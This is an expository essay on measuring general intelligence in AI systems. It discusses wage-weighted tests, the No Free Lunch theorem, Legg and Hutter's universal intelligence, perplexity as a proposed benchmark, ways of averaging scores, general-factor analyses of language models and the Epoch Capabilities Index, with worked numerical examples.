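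Testers can avoid this by fixing the prices at a particular date, as GDPval does with figures from 2024. They then need to explain why that year's economy should define intelligence. In an economy made up mostly of farm work, the same definition would pick out very different abilities.

Defenders of economic tests can reply that every battery of tests needs weights, and that the market supplies weights no researcher had to invent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to give each of their ten abilities 10 points, whereas wages come from the decisions of millions of employers, workers and customers, most of whom have no interest in making a particular model look good. Wages also reflect what people want done, so they are a sensible basis for predicting how AI will affect the economy.

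That is a good reason to use wages to answer questions about the economy, but it doesn't make them a measure of intelligence. The charter's definition works better as a description of a machine that would transform paid work, which was arguably OpenAI's main concern when it wrote the charter.

The market also determines less of the weighting than the reply suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to choose their 44 occupations, but the published win rates are based on 220 tasks, five from each occupation. An occupation with ten times the total wages of another therefore counts no more towards the score.

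## Which tasks count, and how much?

Wages are only one way to decide how much each task should count. Hendrycks and colleagues gave ten abilities equal weight, and Dhar and colleagues left the tester to decide how often each task comes up. Ideally nobody would have to choose, but counting every possible task equally, the obvious way to avoid choosing, rates all systems as equally good.

### Counting every task equally

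In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for a large class of search problems. A small example shows why. Each of three closed boxes in a row either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A system may open two boxes and scores a point for each coin. One system always opens the left and middle boxes. Another opens the middle box, then goes left if it found a coin and right if it didn't. Averaged over the eight arrangements, both score exactly 1. So does every other method, because whatever the first box held, the next box holds a coin in half of the arrangements that remain.

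The theorem covers any finite problem of this kind, provided that no system looks in the same place twice. For any two methods a and b:

$$\sum_f P(y \mid f, m, a) = \sum_f P(y \mid f, m, b)$$

Here f is a problem (a list of what every place contains), m is the number of places the system has searched, and y is the sequence of things it has found. Over all possible problems, both methods find each sequence equally often, so any score based on what they find must be the same for both.

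The tie disappears once some problems count for more than others. If the tester uses only the four arrangements with a coin in the left box, a system that opens the left and middle boxes averages 1.5, while one that opens the middle and right boxes still averages 1.

François Chollet (2017), in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, concluded from the theorem that there is no such thing as general intelligence. This conclusion is too strong, because an even average over all possible problems gives almost all the weight to random ones. With 1,000 boxes instead of three, nearly all the ways of filling them are random jumbles with nothing to learn, and fewer than one in a thousand has a description even eleven bits shorter than a complete list of the contents. The real world is full of patterns, and one system can be better than another at everything people are ever likely to ask of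 it. It must do worse on other problems, but only on ones that nobody meets. The theorem does rule out a measure of general capability that gives every possible task equal weight.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this description into a mathematical measure. The measure includes every task a computer could simulate but gives more weight to simpler ones.

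An environment, in their sense, is anything an agent can deal with step by step. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Chess fits this scheme if the observation is the position on the board and the reward comes at the end for winning. The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

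- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with the total reward in each limited to 1.
- V is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ. Mathematicians call this its *Kolmogorov complexity*.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

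An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Legg and Hutter use a coding in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to no more than 1. The definition is output-based because the measure depends only on what the agent does.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. On an IQ test, you might have to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Test designers treat 10 as the intelligent answer, but the formula 2n⁴ − 20n³ + 70n² − 98n + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on such questions and by Legg and Hutter's measure.

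Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To be sure of K, someone would have to rule out every program shorter than the best one found so far. Some of these programs run for a very long time without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop. A tester can therefore keep finding shorter programs without knowing whether the latest is the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

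In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Joel Veness (2011) estimated the measure by sampling. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only a handful of commands, and ran some simple learning agents in the resulting environments. Short programs come up more often in this kind of sample, so their environments automatically get more weight. The more sophisticated agents generally scored higher, as one would hope.

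### Which programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A chess program may be only a few bits long in a language with a built-in command for chess, whereas it might take thousands of bits in another. To calculate K, someone first has to choose a *reference machine*, which is in effect a programming language.

The choice of programming language hardly matters in much of the theory of computation. A program in one language will run in another if someone adds a translator, so the two values of K never differ by more than the translator's length. But K is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so changing languages can alter an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, if the translator is 100 bits long.

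Suppose there are two environments, A and B. In one language, A takes 3 bits to describe and B takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. In another language, the lengths are swapped.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Υ if A is shorter | Υ if B is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.9 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.028 |
| Agent Y | 0.6 | 1 | 0.106 | 0.144 |

Agent X is more intelligent in the first language and much less intelligent in the second, though neither agent has changed.

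In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice of language can distort the scores. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing, they describe how to build a language in which the shortest programs simulate environments that give zero reward forever after any departure from the rule. In a suitable language, the agent that does nothing comes as close as you like to the highest score any agent could get. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed earlier, by definition gets the top score for its own reference machine, but it can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is subjective.

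A sensible person would avoid such a perverse language, but someone has to decide which languages are perverse. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller (2010) looked for an objective answer by treating a computer as unnatural if other computers need long programs to imitate it. He proved that this approach doesn't produce a fair weighting of computers. A tester would probably choose a familiar language such as Python, which has short commands for the things programmers often want to do. Human priorities would then influence the weights through the language instead of through a list of tasks.

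### Can one task stand for all the others?

A tester could go to the opposite extreme and look for a single task that requires every other ability. Language is the usual candidate, because people can write about almost anything. Turing's imitation game uses it in conversation, but the simpler task of predicting text may require just as much. A system that reliably predicts the digits after problems like "3,417 × 286 =" must be able to multiply, and it may have to solve the crime in a detective story to predict the murderer's name on the last page.

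Claude Shannon (1951) turned this into an experiment in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. He had people guess a text one letter at a time, and estimated from their mistakes that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter. Matt Mahoney (1999) later argued, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, that a program could predict text as well as people do only if it had much of their knowledge. Since 2006 Hutter has offered prize money to anyone who can compress a long extract from Wikipedia into a smaller file than the previous winner did.

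A test based on language has two problems. A crow that uses a stick to reach food would score nothing, so the test can't define intelligence in animals. Language may also leave out much of what people know. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun (2022), in *AI and the Limits of Language*, argued that a system trained on words alone would never come close to human intelligence. Models trained mostly on text have since become very good at mathematics and programming, which weakens the argument about intellectual work, but it is still a good argument about physical skills such as riding a bicycle.

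### Scoring predictions

A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The tester looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next. The *surprisal* of that token is −log₂ p bits, as Greene explains in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026). The average surprisal over a text of T tokens is the *cross-entropy*, and *perplexity* expresses the same result as a number of choices:

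$$H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p_t, \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{H}$$

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens in a row, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits and the perplexity (lower is better) is 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Prediction and compression are the same task. The total surprisal, 6 bits in this example, is also the least space a computer would need to store the three tokens so that anyone with the same model could recover them exactly. Greene notes that practical methods get within a couple of bits of this limit on long texts.

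In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a language model, engineers adjust the model to reduce its cross-entropy on a huge body of text. They call this cross-entropy the *pretraining loss*.

### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. He suggested that companies compare their models by perplexity, which he wrote could provide "a shared benchmark for general intelligence" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants companies to agree on a level of perplexity that they won't go below until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

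OpenAI also published measurements for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

One advantage of a measure like this is that every sentence of new text supplies fresh questions with known answers, so testers don't need experts to write or mark them. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

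But a tester who uses perplexity still has to choose tasks, because someone has to choose the text. When OpenAI used code from its own codebase, the philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models have trained more heavily on code, so their scores might exaggerate their general progress. The choice of text may not matter much in practice. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested 19 models with public weights on mixtures of web pages, code and other material, and found that models that predicted one mixture well usually predicted the others well too. The agreement was weaker for individual sources of text.

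Averaging over tokens is also a choice about weights, because it counts every token equally, whether it is a comma or part of the decisive step in a proof. Suppose a mathematical proof is 1,000 tokens long and its success depends on one unexpected step. A weak model gives the correct token at that point a probability of 1 per cent, and a strong model gives it 50 per cent, so their surprisals are 6.6 bits and 1 bit. If the models do equally well on the other 999 tokens, their averages differ by less than 0.006 bits, though the strong model is much more likely to find the proof.

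This helps explain why a given perplexity is hard to interpret. Pachocki expects models to gain important new capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.7, but he doesn't know which. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go either, because even a perfect system couldn't predict some text, such as a list of winning lottery numbers.

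Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models each need 300 bits for the same page, but one divides it into 120 tokens and the other into 200, they average 2.5 and 1.5 bits per token. Their perplexities are 5.7 and 2.8, though they predict the page equally well. Dividing the bits by the number of letters instead easily solves this problem.

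### What happens after pretraining

A more serious objection is that perplexity measures an unfinished system. After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which they reward a model for doing well on many tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was replying for the company in December, and he published its loss figures in return for OpenAI's. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the later stage, when models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. He also warns, as Lorica reports, that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and leave them time to find better ways of training models.

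The evidence supports Kaplan. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports that their capability scores were 127 and 149. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, perplexity also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten abilities.

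Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress perplexity misses, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale even if they haven't all been tested on the same benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, scores rose 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models with public weights. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov is not sure that the same is true of the leading companies' private models.

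Testers can't get around this by measuring perplexity after reinforcement learning. By then the developers have trained the model to give good answers, and a good answer is often not the most likely continuation of a text. For example, many questions on the internet get wrong replies.

Poor prediction doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, the first Z in a test makes its surprisal infinite and its perplexity the worst possible. They still support OpenAI's proposal, because they think auditors would catch anything that obvious and because some limit on AI development would be better than none. A rough measure may be good enough for that purpose. But as a definition of intelligence,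 perplexity has the same weakness as Turing's test, which is that a very intelligent machine could fail it.

### Adding up the scores

If one task isn't enough, the tester has to combine the results of several, and choosing the weights is only part of the job. Suppose one system scores 50 on each of four tests, and another scores 100, 100, 0 and 0. Their *arithmetic mean*, the ordinary average, is 50 in both cases. The *geometric mean* multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root:

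$$\sqrt[4]{50 \times 50 \times 50 \times 50} = 50, \qquad \sqrt[4]{100 \times 100 \times 0 \times 0} = 0$$

Both rules give the four tests equal weight, but the systems tie under one rule and score almost as far apart as possible under the other.

Both rules belong to a family called the *generalised mean*. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, it is:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

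The exponent p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0.

| p | Name | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 100, 100, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 50 | 71 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | | 50 | 25 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 50 | 0 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 50 | 0 |
| −∞ | Lowest score | 50 | 0 |

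A tester can choose p = 2 to reward exceptional scores, which ranks the specialist first, or p = 0.5 to penalize weak ones, which ranks it second.

The arithmetic mean relies on the scores having equal intervals, which test scores generally lack, so it isn't a neutral option. Say one system scores 50 and 50 on two tests, and another scores 90 and 20. The second has the higher average, 55. Suppose the tester instead reports ten times the square root of each score, which still runs from 0 to 100 and keeps every system in the same order on each test. The first system now scores 70.7 on both tests and moves ahead of the second, which scores 94.9 and 44.7, an average of 69.8. Taking square roots before averaging produces the same ranking as choosing p = 0.5, so we can't tell which p is right without knowing which scale is right.

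*The Geometry of Benchmarks* suggests a way to avoid averaging across different abilities. A system reaches a given level only if it passes a separate threshold for every family of abilities. If the tester rescales the scores and moves the thresholds to match, the same systems pass. Somebody still has to set the thresholds, and a system that just misses one gets no credit for excelling at the rest.

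### A measure that penalises gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues used the arithmetic mean for their total out of 100, so GPT-5 could score well over half despite getting nothing for storing long-term memories. Fourati objects that general intelligence requires competence in every essential ability, just as the weakest component often limits a machine. He therefore works out the generalised mean for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average:

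$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve". A system that scores the same in every ability keeps that score, and an uneven system loses points. Fourati applied this measure to Hendrycks and colleagues' figures, using a total of 58 for GPT-5.

| | Arithmetic (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
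| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

One of GPT-5's ten scores is 0, so its geometric mean should also be 0. It is 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks, which he describes as the smallest competence a test could detect. If he had used 1 per cent of full marks, which is still a terrible score, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39 and its AUC about 36. No test of memory is precise enough to tell one millionth from one hundredth, so the choice of floor is arbitrary, yet it accounts for much of the difference between an AUC of 24 and one of 36.

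The measure is also very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 instead of 0 for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean is only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. That increase would be reasonable if a little memory made all the other abilities usable. We can't tell from the ten scores whether it does, because that depends on how the abilities work together.

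Each of the ten abilities combines smaller ones, so the tester has to choose how to combine those too. GPT-5 scored 70 out of 100 for on-the-spot reasoning, despite scoring zero for adapting to changed rules. Fourati gets 19 with a weighted geometric mean and 5 with an unweighted one. The unweighted score is lower because it counts adaptation as much as any other part.

Fourati offers some outside evidence for the stricter measure. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent, which is closer to the model's AUC of 24 than to 58. This support is weak because designers can make a benchmark as easy or hard as they like. A percentage score on it need not match a percentage of human ability, and an easier set of puzzles would have given results closer to 58.

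A serious gap in one ability also doesn't always rule out general intelligence. Someone blind from birth might score zero for visual processing and get full marks for the other nine abilities. Their arithmetic mean would be 90, but using Fourati's floor, their geometric mean would be 25 and their AUC about 38. Hardly anyone would say this person has little general intelligence, so a zero can't always be as damaging as the formula assumes. A gap in memory is probably worse than a gap in vision, since nearly all long projects depend on remembering what happened earlier. But the formula treats the ten abilities alike, so someone who couldn't store memories but had full marks for everything else would get the same score.

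Penalising gaps makes more sense when the tester has a particular job in mind. If a job needs all of four skills, a system that completely lacks two of them can't do it, and the geometric mean correctly gives zero. If the system works alongside people who can cover for its weaknesses, its strengths may matter more, and the arithmetic mean is a better guide. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the ordinary average together with the stricter one. A reader who saw 58 next to 24 would know that GPT-5 was very uneven, but would need the ten separate scores to learn that its worst problem was memory.

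## Do the scores reflect one underlying ability?

The choice of weights would matter much less if every test measured the same underlying ability. A system that did well on one test would then do well on the rest, and almost any average would put systems in the same order. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether human test scores reflect a single ability, and AI researchers have recently applied the same statistical methods to language models.

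### Spearman's general factor

Spearman based his idea of a general ability partly on school marks. Boys who did well in classics also tended to do well in French and mathematics, and even to be better at telling musical notes apart. When every test correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a *positive manifold*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

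In statistical terms, Spearman's general ability is a *general factor*, usually written g, a single dimension on which people differ and which affects their scores on every test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with g. If two tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for arithmetic, 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.7 for picture puzzles. Arithmetic then correlates at 0.72 with vocabulary and 0.63 with puzzles, and vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with puzzles. A psychologist sees only these three correlations and has to work backwards to the loadings. For arithmetic:

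$$\lambda^2 = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81, \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

The squared loading, 0.81, means that g accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in arithmetic scores. The average across the three tests is 65 per cent. In studies of people, it is typically 40 to 50 per cent.

Three tests will nearly always fit a single factor, so they are poor evidence for one. Four tests can contradict it, because a single factor requires that:

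$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24}$$

The two knowledge tests and two reasoning tests from the earlier Cattell-Horn-Carroll example fail this condition. Their correlations are 0.64 within each pair and 0.32 between the pairs, so the left side is 0.41 and the right side is 0.10. This means g alone can't explain the scores.

Many AI studies use a related method, *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. This sum, called the first component, usually captures more than a general factor does because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test. In the three-test example, it would capture about 76 per cent instead of 65, so percentages from the two methods are not quite comparable.

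### Thomson's many small abilities

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a positive manifold doesn't require a general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests then correlate because their selections overlap.

Imagine 10,000 of these small abilities. Each person has some of them and lacks others, and having one makes no difference to the chance of having another. An arithmetic test draws on 8,100 of them and a vocabulary test on 6,400. If the selections are random, the tests will share about 5,184, and the correlation between them will be:

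$$\frac{5{,}184}{\sqrt{8{,}100 \times 6{,}400}} = 0.72$$

A puzzle test that draws on 4,900 of the small abilities correlates at 0.63 with arithmetic and 0.56 with vocabulary, so all three correlations are the same as before. They match because a test that draws on a proportion p of the small abilities correlates with other tests just as a test with a loading of √p on a general factor would. Someone who had only the scores therefore could not tell whether Spearman's or Thomson's model of the mind produced them.

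Under Thomson's account, there is still a general factor in the statistics, but it only measures how many of the small abilities a person has and doesn't cause anything. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that produces the pattern. Some later theories also include psychometric g without psychological g. According to one of them, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help each other grow, as when a child with a large vocabulary reads more and so learns more words.

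Defenders of psychological g point out that it predicts educational success and performance at work, and that general factors from quite different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. Those are good reasons to take the measurement seriously, but they don't establish what causes the general factor, because two large random selections of Thomson's small abilities would also rank people almost identically.

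### General factors in AI

Ilić and Gignac treated language models like people taking an exam. The final version of their study starts with 3,862 models from a public website in March 2024. They cut the sample to 591 because many models were near copies of one another, which would have exaggerated the correlations between test scores. The 12 tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading and factual knowledge.

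All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. Both figures are higher than they are for people. One reason is that half of the tests had more than 500 questions, too many for a person to answer without getting tired, so luck had less effect on the scores. But the average correlation was still 0.63 among the other six, which had about 50 questions or fewer. Another reason is that the tests were fairly alike. None involved spatial reasoning, for example.

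The researchers planned to fit a general factor above four broad abilities taken from human psychology. That model failed, giving impossible negative variances for two of the four abilities. After looking at the data, they chose the model they report, which has the general factor and one extra factor for knowledge and reading. The evidence for the broad abilities is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the general factor.

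Studies of other samples have given different answers. The *ADELE technical blog* says that an earlier study by Burnell and others found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and it partly attributes such disagreements to too little variety in the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half of the variation. That analysis included tests of video understanding and computer use as well as the usual text questions.

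Epoch also found a weaker second component. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively bad at vision and mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

### Did the general factor decline?

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed as models have. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 that had scores on each of five well-known tests, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. He then divided the models by release date and looked at their scores on four of the tests.

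| Period | Models | Share captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that up to early 2024 the leading companies were all training bigger models on more text, so the models improved at everything together. Then the companies began to specialise, some by tuning their models for programming and others by training them to reason at length before answering.

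That is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to destroy any real relationship between the tests, the first component still captured 64 per cent or more about one time in twenty. With only four models, this would happen more often. The last row of the table is therefore compatible with either no general factor or a strong one. The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 per cent, may have another cause. Models were getting closer to full marks, and when scores bunch near the top, chance accounts for more of the difference between them.

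Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 on the five tests. He takes this to mean that models partly trade one ability for another, such as programming for knowledge. But subtracting the first component from five tests with nearly equal loadings is much like subtracting each model's average score from its scores. Each model's remaining scores then sum to roughly zero, which pushes the correlations towards an average of −1/4 even if there is no trade-off between abilities.

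A much larger sample avoids some of these problems. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. The preferred structure has a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Given pairs of one right and one wrong answer not used in fitting, its predictions identified the right one 95 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a general factor alone. Separate factors without a general one also reached 95 per cent. The general factor therefore adds little to predictions about a benchmark that a model has already partly taken, though it helps to explain why benchmarks correlate.

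### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the idea of a general capability in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Hardly any model has been tested on all of them, and old and new models may have none in common, so an ordinary average would be useless.

Schools have the same problem when students take different exams. Educational testers solve it with *item response theory*, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this method by treating a whole benchmark as if it were one question with a score between 0 and 1. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

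$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.

A benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

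A small example shows how the index can compare models that have never taken the same test.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | not taken |
| Model B | not taken | 73% | 50% |
| Model C | not taken | not taken | 73% |

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, so someone has to fix two of them. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This example likewise puts A at 130 and B at 150. On Test 2, A scores as far below 50 per cent as B scores above it, so the test's difficulty must be halfway between them, at 140. A score of 73 per cent for a model 10 points above the difficulty implies a slope of 0.1. For simplicity, the example uses the same slope for the other tests.

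B scored 50 per cent on Test 3, so that test's difficulty is 150. C scored 73 per cent on it, which puts C 10 points higher, at 160. A and C have no test in common, but they can still be compared on the scale, where they are 30 points apart. The scale also predicts that C would score about 98 per cent on Test 1, which has a difficulty of 120.

In this example, C's place depends on a single result. If C had scored 82 per cent on Test 3, its place would have been 165. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and publishes a range for each model as well as a single figure.

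Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November 2026, beating the previous record of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, Claude Fable 5.2 should score about 60 per cent and GPT-6 Astra about 48 per cent. Both should score above 99 per cent on ARC-AGI, so that benchmark is no longer much use for telling which is better. Epoch needs a steady supply of harder tests to keep the index working.

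The ranges matter when models are close together. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72 per cent, compared with 99 per cent that it is more capable than the older Claude Fable 5.1.

### What the index assumes

Ho and colleagues assumed, rather than discovered, that one number is enough to describe a model. They did this for simplicity and say plainly that it isn't true. With this assumption, the formula accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its mistakes had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that required them to interpret images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

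The index also depends on which benchmarks Epoch collects. Ho and colleagues note that their set probably leans towards subjects such as mathematics. Because the method works with whole benchmarks, splitting one in half and entering the halves separately would roughly double its influence, even with the same questions. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it excels in its field.

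A rise of 10 points counts as the same improvement anywhere on the scale only because of the choice of curve. Ordinary test scores lack equal intervals, so having them would be a real advance if they didn't depend on that choice. But someone could stretch the part of the scale above 150 to twice its length, stretch the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores for every model. A jump from 160 to 170 would then count as 20 points. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without the newer reasoning methods, but this comparison holds only for the scale as Epoch has drawn it.

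### Two unrelated abilities, one factor

A strong general factor can appear even if the abilities are unrelated. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Money could have a similar effect in AI, since spending more on a model could improve several unrelated abilities at once and make their scores correlate.

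Suppose a company trains models to translate Welsh and to solve geometry problems. Nothing that improves one ability improves the other, but customers want both, so the company always splits its training budget equally between them. It trains four models at each of three budgets, and chance raises or lowers each score by five points.

| Training budget | Welsh and geometry scores of the four models |
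|---|---|
| $1 million | 15 and 15, 15 and 25, 25 and 15, 25 and 25 |
| $10 million | 45 and 45, 45 and 55, 55 and 45, 55 and 55 |
| $100 million | 75 and 75, 75 and 85, 85 and 75, 85 and 85 |

Over all twelve models, the two scores correlate at 0.96, and the first principal component captures 98 per cent of the variation, but among the four models with the same budget, the correlation is exactly zero. If the company spent another $10 million on Welsh alone, the geometry scores wouldn't change. A researcher who saw only the scores might well infer a general ability that the models don't have.

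Real models differ in budget by far more than this, and they also differ in age. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on pairs of its benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two benchmarks come from different categories, such as mathematics and programming. It cautions that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose results span many years, because a model from 2025 will outrank one from 2019 on almost any test.

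Krakauer tried to remove the effect of age by subtracting the part of each score predicted by steady improvement over time. The first component's share of the variation then fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Something besides time must therefore connect the scores, but that could be spending, because companies often release a large model and a cheap one in the same month. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, which correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Hardy and colleagues link about 40 per cent of the variation in scores to size. Neither figure measures total spending, which also pays for better data and longer training.

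### A factor is not a level of intelligence

Gignac and a colleague proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the positive manifold itself, whatever level the systems have reached. This would match how psychologists use "general intelligence", which people of every level of ability have to some degree. Ilić and Gignac describe this earlier proposal but call their own factor "artificial general ability". They think the factor may reflect what the models learned in training more than an ability to deal with anything new.

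The proposal has an odd consequence, because factor analysis finds only abilities that vary among the systems tested. If only one AI existed, it would have no general factor, even if it could do everything a person can. A group of very bad chatbots could have a strong one, provided that those that did better on one task also did better on the others. A general factor describes a population, so it isn't enough by itself to establish whether any particular machine is intelligent.

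If benchmark scores rise and fall together, one number can summarize them with little loss of information, regardless of why they do. The reason matters, though, when someone uses that number to argue that a company has improved a single thing called intelligence, and that everything else will improve with it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs success at seemingly unrelated tasks, and the only way to make a model better at anything is to raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and companies improve all of them because customers want them all. Thomson's account falls in between, since work on one task would help with others to the extent that they share small abilities.

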